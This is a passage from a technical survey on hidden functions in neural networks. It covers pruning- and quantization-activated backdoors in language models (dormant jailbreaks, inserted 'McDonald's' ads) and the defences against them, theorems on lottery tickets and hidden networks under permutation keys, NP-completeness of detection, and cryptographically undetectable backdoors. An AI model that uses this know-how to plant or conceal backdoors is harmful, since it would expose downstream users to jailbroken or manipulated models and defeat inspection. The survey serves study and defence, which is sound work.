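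SparseGPT probably resists the attack because its final step adjusts the surviving weights to match the outputs of the published model's layers. Those layers include the compensation, so this step may restore some of what the pruning removed.

The attacked models looked ordinary before pruning. The attack changed the three main models' average scores on five benchmarks by between −2.9 and +1.2 points. The attacked Llama seemed safer than the original, answering 2.0% of harmful requests instead of 7.3%, which might encourage people to download it.

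The attacker faces a trade-off in how many weights to repair, because repairing too few leaves the misbehaviour visible before pruning, while repairing too many lets some repaired weights survive pruning and continue to suppress it. Restoring refusals to harmful requests took the fewest weights, perhaps because the original model had already learned to refuse.

### Defences for pruned language models

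Egashira and colleagues also looked for defences, using the jailbreak as their example. This table gives the success rates, in percent, after pruning the same three models by 50%.

| Defence | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0–89.3 | 80.7–93.0 |
| Refusals as the sample text | 0.1–3.7 | 86.7–93.3 |
| Restoring the repaired weights | 0.0–3.7 | 1.3–14.0 |
| Restoring a guess at the repaired weights | 3.3–54.7 | 35.7–75.3 |

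The first defence gives the pruning method examples of harmful requests and refusals in place of general text. It nearly eliminated the jailbreak under SparseGPT, which uses the text to adjust the remaining weights, but had almost no effect under Wanda, which uses the text only to choose which weights to remove. It also lowered the benchmark scores of models pruned with SparseGPT by 3.6 points on average.

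Putting the repaired weights back into the pruned model works well, but the user has to know which weights were repaired. In the practical version, the user assumes they are the lowest-scoring weights in the attacked model, which is a poor guess because the repair raises their scores. If the attacker started from a public model, however, a user could download the original and calculate the scores there, or compare the two files to see which weights had changed.

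Fine-tuning the pruned model on general instruction data improved its abilities but left the jailbreak in place. When half the data consisted of refusals to harmful requests, the jailbreak's success rate fell almost to zero within five training steps. Quantizing the pruned model as well made little difference.

The defences that use refusals require the user to guess how the model will misbehave. Examples of refusals would do little, for instance, to stop a pruned model from advertising hamburgers.

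### One model for many transformations

The 2025 attack works only with pruning. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) reran it on a model meant to insert "McDonald's" and got a 67% success rate after pruning with Wanda but only 8% after quantization. They then built models that misbehave after pruning, quantization or merging with another model. They treat each of these as a small disturbance of the weights, and train the model to behave well with its published weights and badly with disturbed ones.

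The researchers attacked four language models with three kinds of misbehaviour and applied 13 transformations to each of the twelve resulting models. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the misbehaviour appeared at least 20% of the time, which is a low threshold. Results for pruning varied widely. Deleting 20% of the weights by magnitude gave success rates of 90% to 99%, while the range was 9% to 94% with Wanda and 15% to 83% with SparseGPT. Removing whole layers activated the jailbreak at least 65% of the time but often failed to activate the other two misbehaviours.

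The attack's success also depends on how much the user prunes. A Llama model pruned with Wanda inserted "McDonald's" into 2% of its answers at 10% sparsity, 47% at 20% and 98% at 30%. A tester who pruned only lightly could therefore miss the attack.

Some changes that Zhan and colleagues had not prepared the models for also activated the inserted content. Five of six other compression methods did so almost every time. Ordinary fine-tuning could also activate it. After 100 steps of training on Wikipedia text, the Llama model inserted the name into 71% of its answers, although training on programming examples had no such effect.

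This sensitivity makes the published model perform somewhat worse. The version of Llama with the dormant jailbreak scored 51.8% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 63.4% for the original. Zhan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores don't easily reveal the attack, but anybody who had the original for comparison could notice a drop of that size.

### Testing a mask that everyone can apply

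Because there is no key, an inspector can prune a suspect model and test the result. Magnitude pruning at 20% would have activated all twelve of Zhan and colleagues' models at least 90% of the time, so one test that takes little compute could have exposed most of them.

It would not have exposed them all, because four of the twelve also needed a trigger. After pruning, these models answered in Chinese if the prompt contained a certain three-word phrase. Without the phrase, they did so at most 2% of the time under magnitude pruning. The pruned image classifiers also have triggers. Pruning such a network turns the hidden misbehaviour into an ordinary backdoor, which the inspector still has to find.

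Zhan and colleagues, like Tian and colleagues five years earlier, urge people to test models in the form they will use. Guo, Brau and colleagues recommend repeating the backdoor checks after pruning and again after any fine-tuning. The makers of pruning tools don't seem to have published a response to these attacks or built such a check into their software.

vLLM's compression library, LLM Compressor, has stopped supporting 2:4 sparsity for another reason. In December, *2:4 Sparse Llama FP8* (Marques, Kurtić and colleagues, 2024) was still promoting it for vLLM, with 30% lower latency and 20% higher throughput on average. By version 0.10.0, vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* warned that the library no longer supported sparse compression "due to lack of hardware support and user interest". The page does not mention security, and it still lists SparseGPT among the available algorithms.

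The lack of interest is understandable. *SlideSparse*, by Chi, Zou and Wei, reports that 2:4 pruning cut the reasoning accuracy of the language model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%, and few people would deploy a model that had lost so much. The 2:4 results for language models therefore matter less than they did when Egashira and colleagues chose their targets. Image classifiers tolerate 2:4 pruning much better, as the accuracy figures in *Silent Until Sparse* show.

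Quantization is still more common than pruning as a way to shrink a language model, and defences against the equivalent attack are further along. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes one for a user who doesn't know whether the model is compromised or what it might do. It compares the model's internal activity on harmless prompts before and after quantization, and repairs the differences. No one seems to have published a comparable defence for pruning.

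## Theorems on why large networks contain other networks, and what a key must carry

The supermask experiments showed that a random network can recognise pictures once somebody finds the right mask for it. This is possible largely because a wide network has so many combinations of weights that some combination comes close to any much smaller network. Theorists have proved this fairly generally for masks, and in a much narrower case for permutations. Counting combinations also helps in judging what a working key proves, because a long enough key can contain a hidden network by itself.

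### A path for every weight

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that strong lottery tickets exist. The target can be any network with ℓ layers whose weights are small enough that no layer enlarges its input. The random network has 2ℓ layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask that brings its output within ε of the target's for every input of length at most 1. The required width is polynomial in the target's size, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

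The proof rebuilds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by a weight w. In the random network, x can travel through a neuron in the middle, which multiplies it by one random weight on the way in and another on the way out. If the product of the two happens to be close to w, the mask keeps that path and switches off the others. ReLU blocks negative numbers, so each path works only for inputs of one sign. The proof therefore keeps two paths, based on the identity

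w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x)

When w is positive, the first term handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Each layer of the target takes up two layers of the random network, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

The surviving subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor. But the random network must contain an enormous number of candidate paths, because a random path is rarely accurate enough. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) puts the width that this proof requires at about d⁵ℓ²/ε² for a target of width d and depth ℓ, with error ε. For a two-layer target with 500 neurons per layer and an error of 0.01, that is more than 10^18 neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors. The random network in which Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 had only about three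 times as many weights as the ResNet-34, so the theorem fell far short of explaining the experiments.

### Adding up several random numbers

Pensia and colleagues closed most of this gap by keeping several paths for each weight and letting them add up. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random network offers five paths, with weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.45, −0.2 and 0.08. The closest single number is 0.45, which is off by 0.08. But

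0.9 − 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.38

is off by only 0.01, and none of the other 31 subsets comes closer. The mask that selects these paths is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1).

The subset-sum problem is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. George Lueker proved in 1998 that, for some constant C, a list of C·log(1/ε) numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is long enough that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every target between −½ and ½ is within ε of some subset's sum. A rough argument suggests why the length is logarithmic. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, so if their sums were spread evenly, each added number would halve the gaps between them, and an error of ε would take about log₂(1/ε) numbers. The argument is only rough because the sums share the same few numbers and so are not independent.

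A more recent proof by Arthur da Cunha and colleagues makes it easier to see where the logarithm comes from. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) adapts this proof to whole numbers. A target is reachable if some subset of the numbers drawn so far has a sum close enough to it. When a new number X is drawn, a target z becomes reachable if z − X already was. In the example, no subset of the first four numbers has a sum within 0.01 of 0.37. But one subset sums to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is within 0.01 of 0.37 − 0.08 = 0.29, so drawing 0.08 makes 0.37 reachable.

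While fewer than half of the targets are reachable, each new number enlarges the reachable set by at least an eighth on average. After that, each new number shrinks the unreachable set by at least an eighth on average. Both changes are exponential, so each tenfold increase in precision lengthens the list by only a fixed amount.

Using a list takes far fewer random numbers than repeated attempts with a single one. Coming within 0.01 of a target with a single random number takes about 100 attempts on average, while Pensia and colleagues used lists of about 21 numbers in their experiment. For an error of 0.0001, the figures are about 10,000 attempts and a list of about 40 numbers.

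To extend this from one weight to a whole network, the proof finds one subset for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, repeats this for every weight in a layer, and then shows that the small errors don't grow too large as they pass from layer to layer. To save neurons, all the neurons in a layer share the same random neurons in the middle, each connected to them by its own weights. The random network then has to be wider than the target only by a factor of about log(dℓ/ε). For the target with 500 neurons per layer, that means thousands of neurons instead of 10^18, again ignoring constants. Laurent Orseau and colleagues independently proved a logarithmic result in the same year, but according to Pensia and colleagues, it needed an unusual distribution of random weights and a width that grows with d² instead of d.

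With high probability, a single random network of this kind contains every target of the given shape at once, each under its own mask. Pensia and colleagues also show that the logarithm is unavoidable, at least for networks of fixed depth. A network with m weights has only 2^m masks, while a d-by-d grid of weights specified to within ε has roughly (1/ε)^(d²) possibilities. So m has to be at least about d²·log₂(1/ε), or there would be more targets than masks.

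One test of the construction used a network that classified MNIST digits with 97.19% accuracy. Each of its 397,000 weights got its own list of random numbers, and an optimisation program chose the best subset of each list. The rebuilt network used about 3.7 million random numbers and was exactly as accurate as the original. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

A second test used edge-popup, which searches for a good mask without knowing any target weights. Random networks with about the same number of weights but different layouts reached noticeably different accuracies. A good mask may therefore exist even if a practical algorithm doesn't find it.

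### Weights with limited precision

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so a subset of random weights can sometimes add up to a target weight exactly. *Quantization vs Pruning* (Kumar and Natale, 2025) treats the weights as whole numbers between −M and M and uses an earlier result about splitting a list of n numbers into two parts whose sums differ by a given amount. For long lists, there are usually a great many such splits if n is larger than log₂M and usually none if it is smaller. With M = 128, roughly the range of an 8-bit weight, the threshold is about 7 numbers.

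From this they prove that pruning a random network can produce an exact copy of any target with rounded weights. If the rounding step is δ, it is enough for the random network to be wider than the target by a factor of about log(1/δ), and they prove that a much smaller factor is not enough. The weak point is that the guaranteed probability of success improves very slowly, since halving the bound on the chance of failure takes lists 128 times as long.

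In July 2026, Kumar and colleagues proved that the chance of failure actually falls exponentially as the lists grow. They also connected the exact and approximate results. When the weights have a rounding step of δ and the allowed error is ε, the length of each list depends on

log((1 + δ)/(ε + δ))

As δ shrinks to zero, the weights become continuous and the expression becomes log(1/ε), as in the theorem of Pensia and colleagues. If ε is zero, the copy must be exact and the expression becomes log(1/δ + 1), as in the 2025 theorem.

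Kumar and colleagues then rounded the roughly 25 million weights of a ResNet-50 to 8 bits and solved a subset-sum problem to match each one. This took about 33 minutes on a CPU without parallel processing, or less than 0.0001 seconds per weight, compared with about 7 seconds of processor time per weight in the 2020 experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from the lower precision, which keeps each problem small. Subset sum is hard for long lists of large numbers, but a short list of small numbers has few subsets to try. Kumar and colleagues report only the solving time, not the accuracy of an assembled network.

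These fast calculations all copy the weights of a finished network. Without one, an algorithm has to find a mask from the data alone. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. Edge-popup often does well in practice but has no guarantee.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems require random weights and a network larger than its target, but several other conditions are easy to relax. Pensia and colleagues note that the weights can follow a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, and that the target can use many activation functions other than ReLU. Later researchers extended the results to convolutional networks and found a construction that has ℓ + 1 layers instead of 2ℓ but is wider.

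The assumption that the weights are independent is harder to relax, and a carrier doesn't satisfy it because its weights were trained on a public task. The theorems therefore don't establish that a published classifier contains any particular hidden network under some mask, although it may well. They also don't cover the public task, since a random network has none.

The theorems are also stronger than a sender needs. They guarantee a close copy of any target network on every input, but a sender needs only one of the many networks that do the secret task well on ordinary pictures. This is probably why masks work in experiments with much less surplus width than the proofs require.

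A mask over whole neurons is much weaker than a mask over single weights. Malach and colleagues studied random networks with one middle layer and proved that deleting whole neurons from that layer is about as powerful as keeping them all and training only the weights leading out of it. Earlier researchers had shown that training only those weights can't imitate even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of neurons or the size of the weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This fits the designs of Li and colleagues, whose keys remove whole filters. The filters that remain are already trained on the secret task, so these designs don't rely on finding the secret network among random filters.

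### Training by reordering alone

Hiding a network with a permutation is harder than hiding one with a mask because a permutation can't discard weights. Every weight has to go somewhere, including those the hidden network doesn't need.

In 2020, Qiu and Suda trained image classifiers by reordering their initial random weights without changing any values. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (Cai, Chen and Qiao, 2024) reports that the method matched or beat ordinary training. It was attractive mainly for hardware, because a chip could hold fixed weights and change only the connections between them. Any series of permutations amounts to one permutation, so the result of this training is a single reordering of the starting weights, which for a hidden network would be a very long key.

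Cai and colleagues proved the first theorem about this method. They consider a network with one input, between 0 and 1, and one middle layer of ReLU neurons. The neurons come in pairs, one responding to inputs above a certain point and the other to inputs below it. The weights leading out of the layer also come in pairs, p and −p, and training reorders them without changing their values. If the layer is wide enough, the network can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen error using some order of these weights. When the weights are evenly spaced, reordering alone is enough. When they are random, the result holds with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that training can also shift and rescale the output.

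The proof first replaces the function with a staircase of small, equal steps. Four pairs of neurons make each step, with their weights arranged so that the output stays constant on either side of it. The difficulty is what to do with all the other weights. If the two neurons in a pair receive p and −p, their contributions combine into a straight line:

p·ReLU(z) − p·ReLU(−z) = p·z

Arranged this way, the leftover weights produce straight lines, and those with opposite slopes largely cancel. A mask would switch these weights off instead.

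The permutation theorem is much narrower than the theorems for masks. It covers only functions of a single number, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The evidence on permuting large image classifiers therefore comes from experiments.

### Copying a trained network by sorting

Guo and colleagues tested how much a freely chosen permutation can change a network with nothing hidden in it. They trained one network on a public task and another, separately, on a secret task. They then reordered the first network's weights using min-cost matching, which assigns each weight to a position so that the total difference between the two networks is as small as possible.

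If the separately trained network has the weights (1.2, 2.7, −0.8, 1.8), the best order for the four weights from earlier, (2, −1, 1, 3), is (1, 3, −1, 2), which puts each weight within 0.3 of its target. For lists of single numbers, the matching amounts to sorting both lists and pairing the numbers in order.

The table gives test accuracies in percent for ResNet50 with group normalization. The matched networks come from this procedure, and the planted networks come from joint training on both tasks. Networks trained on one task alone reached 93.35% on CIFAR-10 and 97.87% on SVHN.

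| Secret task | Public task | Matched | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.60 | 92.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.46 | 93.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 89.51 | 92.48 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.36 | 97.39 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.02 | 97.45 |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 93.45 | 96.95 |

In their text, Guo and colleagues give the first planted network's error as 8.16%, but the accuracy in their table implies 7.16%.

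The matched networks, which nobody had prepared, scored only 1.6 to 4.4 points lower than the planted ones. This is probably because trained layers have similar, roughly bell-shaped weight distributions. When two lists of tens of thousands of numbers have similar distributions, numbers with the same rank are nearly equal. The carrier therefore contributes little more than a supply of suitable values. Everything specific to CIFAR-10 came from the separately trained CIFAR-10 network, and the matching encoded it in the permutation.

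### How many bits a key can hold

A key of b bits has 2^b possible values, so it can select at most 2^b arrangements of a carrier. The key's length therefore limits how much information its maker could have put into it.

| Key | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Free choice of mask over all of ResNet50 | 25.6 million |
| Free choice of permutation for one layer of 36,864 weights | 506,000 |
| List of swaps for the 180-million-weight TLM | 48,000 |
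| Typical seed | 256 |

The figure for the permutation is the base-2 logarithm of the 10^152,336 possible orders. The permutations for all the layers of ResNet50 take roughly 470 million bits in total. The weights take 820 million bits, at 32 bits each, so the full permutation is more than half as long as the network.

This difference in length helps explain why matching works between networks of the same size, while the theorems on masks need a larger network. In the layer of 36,864 weights, a permutation carries almost 14 bits per weight, enough to specify each value quite precisely. A mask carries one bit per weight, so it needs several random weights to specify each target weight. The lower bound of Pensia and colleagues uses the same kind of count.

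A long key fitted to a carrier can itself contain the hidden function, as the matched permutations do, but a 256-bit seed is too short to hold an image classifier. It can only pick one of about 10^77 permutations, a tiny share of the 10^152,336 that exist for a single layer. If the seed turns the carrier into a good classifier for the secret task, the carrier's weights must already have been suited to that permutation, and training is the only plausible way for that to happen. This conclusion follows from the numbers above, though neither Guo and colleagues nor El Feghali and colleagues draw it in full.

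Suppose nobody prepared the carrier, and a fraction p of all permutations would make it do the secret task well. If the generator's output behaves like random permutations, the chance that at least one of the 2^256 seeds produces a good one is at most about 2^256·p. This fraction is hard to estimate for image classification, because pictures of the same kind resemble one another and a network might separate some of them by luck. It is much easier to estimate for random facts.

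### The tiered models as a check

The invented biographies that El Feghali and colleagues stored in their 180-million-weight model are random facts of this kind. They drew each salary from about 400,000 whole-dollar amounts, so specifying one salary takes about 18.6 bits and specifying all 400 takes about 7,400. Specifying all four attributes in every biography takes roughly 15,600 bits. If a 256-bit seed had generated the model's key, the chance that any seed could make an unprepared model recall every salary would be less than 1 in 2^7,000.

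The actual key was a list of swaps. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that its shortest encoding takes 5.85 KiB, or about 48,000 bits, which is several times more than it takes to encode the biographies. The 880 swaps they list for this model seem to need less than half that many bits, but that would still be enough to encode all the salaries. The key's length alone therefore can't show that the facts are in the weights. In principle, somebody with enough computing power could have searched for a list of swaps that made an unprepared model produce the right answers.

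The way they chose the key rules this out. They generated it at random and pretrained the model with it before introducing any biographies. A random key contains no information about salaries, however long it is, so the hidden network's perfect recall must come from training the weights.

The Spanish experiment supports the same conclusion less strongly. The LoRA adapter that matched the hidden network's Spanish took up 3 MiB, 560 times as much as the key. El Feghali and colleagues explain that a key specifies only which positions to rearrange, while an adapter has to store the values that go there. This comparison isn't a proof, because the adapter may be much larger than it needs to be.

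Keys of this type grow with the model. A model with 100 billion weights would need an estimated 266 KiB key, large enough to hold the text of a short novel. A fitted key of that size could itself contain a lot of dangerous information, and whether the developer drew the key at random matters much more than its length. The developer could also avoid the problem by generating the swaps from a short seed.

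### What a working key proves

Finding a permutation that makes a network do a secret task is therefore no evidence that anyone hid a second network in it. But a short key that works is strong evidence, because a network with nothing deliberately hidden in it would almost certainly have no such key.

The key's length has to include everything else the receiver needs to recover the hidden network. Anyone who designs the extraction procedure could hide information in it, for instance in an odd rule for listing the weights before shuffling them. Standard procedures leave less room for this. Ordinary batch normalization can also lengthen the key. If the receiver privately keeps the hidden network's roughly 53,000 means and variances, they add about 1.7 million bits to a key that would otherwise be a short password.

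The secret task must also be hard to do by luck. A random permutation has about a one in 1,024 chance of answering ten yes-or-no questions correctly, so a claimant could soon find a seed that passed such a test on any network. Trying a trillion seeds would get about 40 such answers right, but producing 400 salaries would take about 2^7,400 attempts. In practice, the number of seeds somebody could have tried limits a false claim more tightly than the length of the seed does, since nobody can try close to 2^256 seeds.

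A key's length is also easier to check than its randomness. An outsider who sees a long list of swaps can't easily tell whether the developer drew it at random or fitted it to the finished weights. A dated record of the key from before training would rule out fitting, because the finished weights didn't exist yet.

The same reasoning applies to keys that do more than rearrange weights. PUSNet's keys are too short to contain a decoder for hidden pictures, so the decoder's abilities must come from the published weights.

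An inspector without the key is worse off than a claimant who has it. Searching only among short keys would keep the inspector from mistaking an innocent network for a carrier, but there are far too many short keys to try unless the sender chose a weak password.

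## Proofs that hidden functions are hard to detect

An inspector can't try every possible key. Guo and colleagues argue that a cleverer search wouldn't find a hidden network either, because one version of the inspector's problem is NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases of the problem. Cryptographers have proved stronger results about typical cases, but those results apply to backdoors activated by a trigger in the input, not to hidden networks.

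### The inspector's problem

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a completed sudoku is quick to check, even if it took a long time to solve. A problem in NP is **NP-complete** if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem.

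Guo and colleagues call their version of the problem EXISTS-PERM. The inspector has a network h, a set of n labelled examples of the secret task, a measure of loss ℓ and a threshold L. The question is whether some permutation π gives

(1/n)·Σ ℓ(h_π(xᵢ), yᵢ) < L

where h_π is the network with its weights permuted. EXISTS-PERM is in NP, because the inspector can check any proposed permutation by applying it and measuring the loss. To prove that it is NP-complete, Guo and colleagues use reductions, which translate a problem already known to be NP-complete into EXISTS-PERM.

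### A logic puzzle written as a network

The first reduction starts from a problem called 1-in-3-SAT, which has true-or-false variables and clauses of three items each. Each item is a variable or its negation. A solution assigns values to the variables so that exactly one item in every clause is true.

The network in this reduction is a single weighted sum, w·x, with one weight per variable. Some weights are +1 and the rest are −1, and the permutation determines which variables get +1, which stands for "true". Each clause becomes one example, whose input has a 1 for each plain variable, a −1 for each negated variable and a 0 for each variable not in the clause. Each true item in the clause therefore adds 1 to the sum, and each false item subtracts 1. The target output is always −1.

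Take the clause "A, not B, C", whose input is (1, −1, 1):

| A | B | C | True items | Output | Distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| False | True | False | 0 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 2 |
| True | False | False | 2 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| True | False | True | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 |

The output equals the target only when exactly one item is true, and otherwise differs from it by at least 2. With m clauses, one failed clause raises the average loss to at least 2/m. If L is 2/m, the answer to EXISTS-PERM is yes exactly when a permutation can satisfy every clause.

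A permutation can't change how many weights are +1, so the reduction has to fix the number of true variables in advance. It calls the inspector's method once for each possible number, which is still fast. The strictest definition of NP-completeness allows only one call. One call is enough if the reduction adds as many dummy variables as there are real ones, leaves them out of every clause, and uses equal numbers of +1 and −1. The dummies then take whichever weights the real variables don't use.

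### A seating problem written as a classifier

The second reduction covers classifiers, where the loss is the share of wrong answers. It starts from the cyclic ordering problem, which resembles seating guests at a round table. A triple such as (Ann, Ben, Cat) means that someone walking clockwise from Ann must reach Ben before Cat. The problem is to decide whether one seating plan can satisfy every triple in a list.

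The network is again a weighted sum, now with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on. A permutation assigns each guest one of these numbers as a seat. Every triple produces three examples, which test whether Ben's number is higher than Ann's, Cat's higher than Ben's, and Ann's higher than Cat's. The correct label is always "yes".

No plan can make all three answers "yes", because the seat numbers would have to keep rising all the way round the table. If Ann, Ben and Cat sit in seats 1, 2 and 3, or in seats 2, 3 and 1, two answers are "yes". If they sit in the wrong order, only one is. The lowest possible error rate is therefore one third, and only a plan that satisfies every triple reaches it. Guo and colleagues set L just above one third, so a fast method for EXISTS-PERM would also solve the seating problem.

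### What NP-completeness leaves open

Guo and colleagues call detection computationally infeasible in their abstract, but in their closing discussion they limit the claim to the problem "in its general form", which is much closer to what they proved.

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-completeness implies that any fast method must fail on some cases, but those cases may not include the networks a sender would publish. The cases in the proofs are weighted sums with hand-picked weights and examples that encode puzzles. The proofs don't connect these untrained sums to a ResNet50 trained on photographs.

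*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) explains the same problem with a simple backdoor design that doesn't work. The attacker puts a hard logic puzzle inside a network and uses its solution as the trigger. For any particular puzzle, though, there is a fast detector that has the solution built in. NP-completeness guarantees that for each detector there is some hard puzzle, but the attacker needs to generate puzzles that are hard for all detectors at once.

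The number of permutations doesn't prove that a hidden function is hard to detect either. Guo and colleagues suspect that there are too many permutations for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a search method that makes many small random changes, but a large set of candidates can still be easy to search. For example, sorting the weights of one ResNet50 layer by size finds the one correct order among all possible orders in a fraction of a second.

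Another difficulty is that a suitable permutation can exist without anyone having planted it, as the min-cost matching experiment showed, so the answer to EXISTS-PERM can be "yes" for a network with nothing hidden in it. The matched networks were only a few points less accurate than the planted ones, so a useful threshold L would have to fall in that narrow gap, and a better matching method might close it.

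An inspector may also be able to detect a carrier without solving EXISTS-PERM. If joint training left the weights with a slightly unusual distribution, a statistical test could detect that. The theorem doesn't cover such tests. It also doesn't account for the sender's short key, which limits the sender to the permutations that a seed can generate.

### What an average-case proof has to show

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, replaced informal claims about stealth with a definition from cryptography. The definition can be described as a game in which a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give an inspector a network from an honest training procedure or one from the attacker's, and the inspector guesses which it is. The inspector's advantage is twice the share of correct guesses, minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing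 and 1 for a perfect detector. An inspector who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

A backdoor is undetectable if, for every inspector with a realistic amount of computing time, the advantage over guessing whether a network has the backdoor shrinks towards zero as the networks grow. This is an average-case guarantee, because it covers the networks that the attacker's procedure typically produces. It depends on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard for randomly generated cases.

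The guarantee also depends on what the inspector can see. The first construction of Goldwasser and colleagues works with any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only send it inputs and read its outputs. It adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When the attacker puts a valid signature in the least significant digits of an input, the network gives the attacker's answer. To find such an input, an inspector would have to forge a signature. However, the construction does not try to hide the check from someone who examines the weights.

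### Backdoors in random features

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that they argue are undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights. These work only in networks with a single hidden layer, where the weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights out of it. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

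In the main version, each neuron multiplies the input x by random weights g, adds a random shift b and computes cos(2π(g·x + b)). The attacker chooses the weights so that the product of g and a secret vector is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every neuron's output and therefore of the network's answer.

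The weights look normally distributed to anyone without the secret vector. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which some encryption also relies on. However, the trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and recover the secret vector.

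### Sparse PCA and planted clique

The second version uses a problem called **Sparse PCA detection**. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. In the detection problem, the inspector receives t lists of d random numbers and has to decide between two possibilities:

- every number is independent, with a variance of 1
- the lists vary more along one secret direction v, where their variance is 1 + θ

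The direction is sparse, which means that only k of its d entries are nonzero.

Suppose there are 10,000 lists of 10,000 numbers, 100 entries of v are nonzero and equal, and θ is 0.5. Each of the 100 affected positions has a variance of 1.005 instead of 1, a difference too small to notice. Anyone who knows v can combine these positions into a single quantity with a variance of 1.5, which is easy to detect. An inspector who doesn't know v and tries every set of 100 positions would have to check about 10^242 of them.

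Faster methods exist, but they seem to need a stronger signal. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state the usual assumption: when k is no larger than about √d, no fast method succeeds if θ is far enough below

k·√(log d / t)

In the example, this expression is about 3.

The main evidence for the assumption is a link to another problem, **planted clique**. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends, the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have roughly 20 members. If 50 people chosen at random are then all made friends with each other, their group is far too large to have arisen by chance, but finding it seems to be hard. Researchers widely believe that no fast method can detect a planted group much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 100.

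A planted clique leaves a small block of related entries in the table of friendships, much as a sparse direction leaves a small set of related positions in a list of numbers. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet used this similarity to show that a fast detector for Sparse PCA would also detect planted cliques. Later researchers extended this result.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second version uses ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights. The network outputs "yes" if the neurons' average output exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the weights with extra variance along a secret sparse direction v, then adds a multiple of v to an input to raise the average.

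This classifier is more a proof of concept than a realistic one. With inputs of length 1 and θ = 1, adding 2v raises the average output from about 0.40 to 1.20. But the same change would also raise the average to 0.89 in a clean network, because the average of many such neurons depends mostly on the length of the input.

The parameters allowed in the proof also seem too large to hide the direction v. Goldwasser and colleagues allow about as many neurons as inputs and a constant θ, even when v is very sparse. Suppose there are a million neurons and a million inputs, θ is 1, and v involves 32 inputs. The weights attached to those 32 inputs would have about 3% more variance than the others, while chance would typically change the variance measured for an input by only 0.14%. An inspector could therefore find the 32 inputs by measuring the variance of the weights attached to each input. To hide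 v, the attacker would need fewer neurons or a smaller θ, and a smaller θ requires a larger change to the input.

### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectability to networks of any design, if honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks before release. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled.

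An honest supplier converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a test to the circuit before obfuscating it. The test feeds part of the input to a pseudo-random generator, which might expand 128 bits to 256, and compares the result with a stored number. If they match, a second circuit computes the output.

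The argument for undetectability compares three circuits:

1. The attacker's circuit stores a number that the generator produces from a secret seed. Anyone with the seed can pass the test.
2. The next circuit is identical except that the stored number is truly random. An inspector who could tell it from the attacker's would have broken the generator.
3. The honest circuit has no working test. A random 256-bit number has at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of being one the generator can produce, so the test in the second circuit almost certainly never passes. The second and third circuits then always give the same outputs, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.

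If an inspector can't tell the first circuit from the second, or the second from the third, they can't tell the attacker's circuit from the honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues add a digital signature so that someone who sees one working trigger can't use it to make others.

The second circuit can be an entire malicious language model, so this comes close to hiding one network inside another, except that the key goes into the input and the weights stay where they are. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Choudhary and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation remains impractical. Suppliers don't normally obfuscate their networks in this way, so an obfuscated network would look very unusual today.

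### A backdoor in pretrained classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues tried to bring a Sparse PCA guarantee to networks used in practice. Their method takes a trained image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the features extracted by earlier layers into a score for each class.

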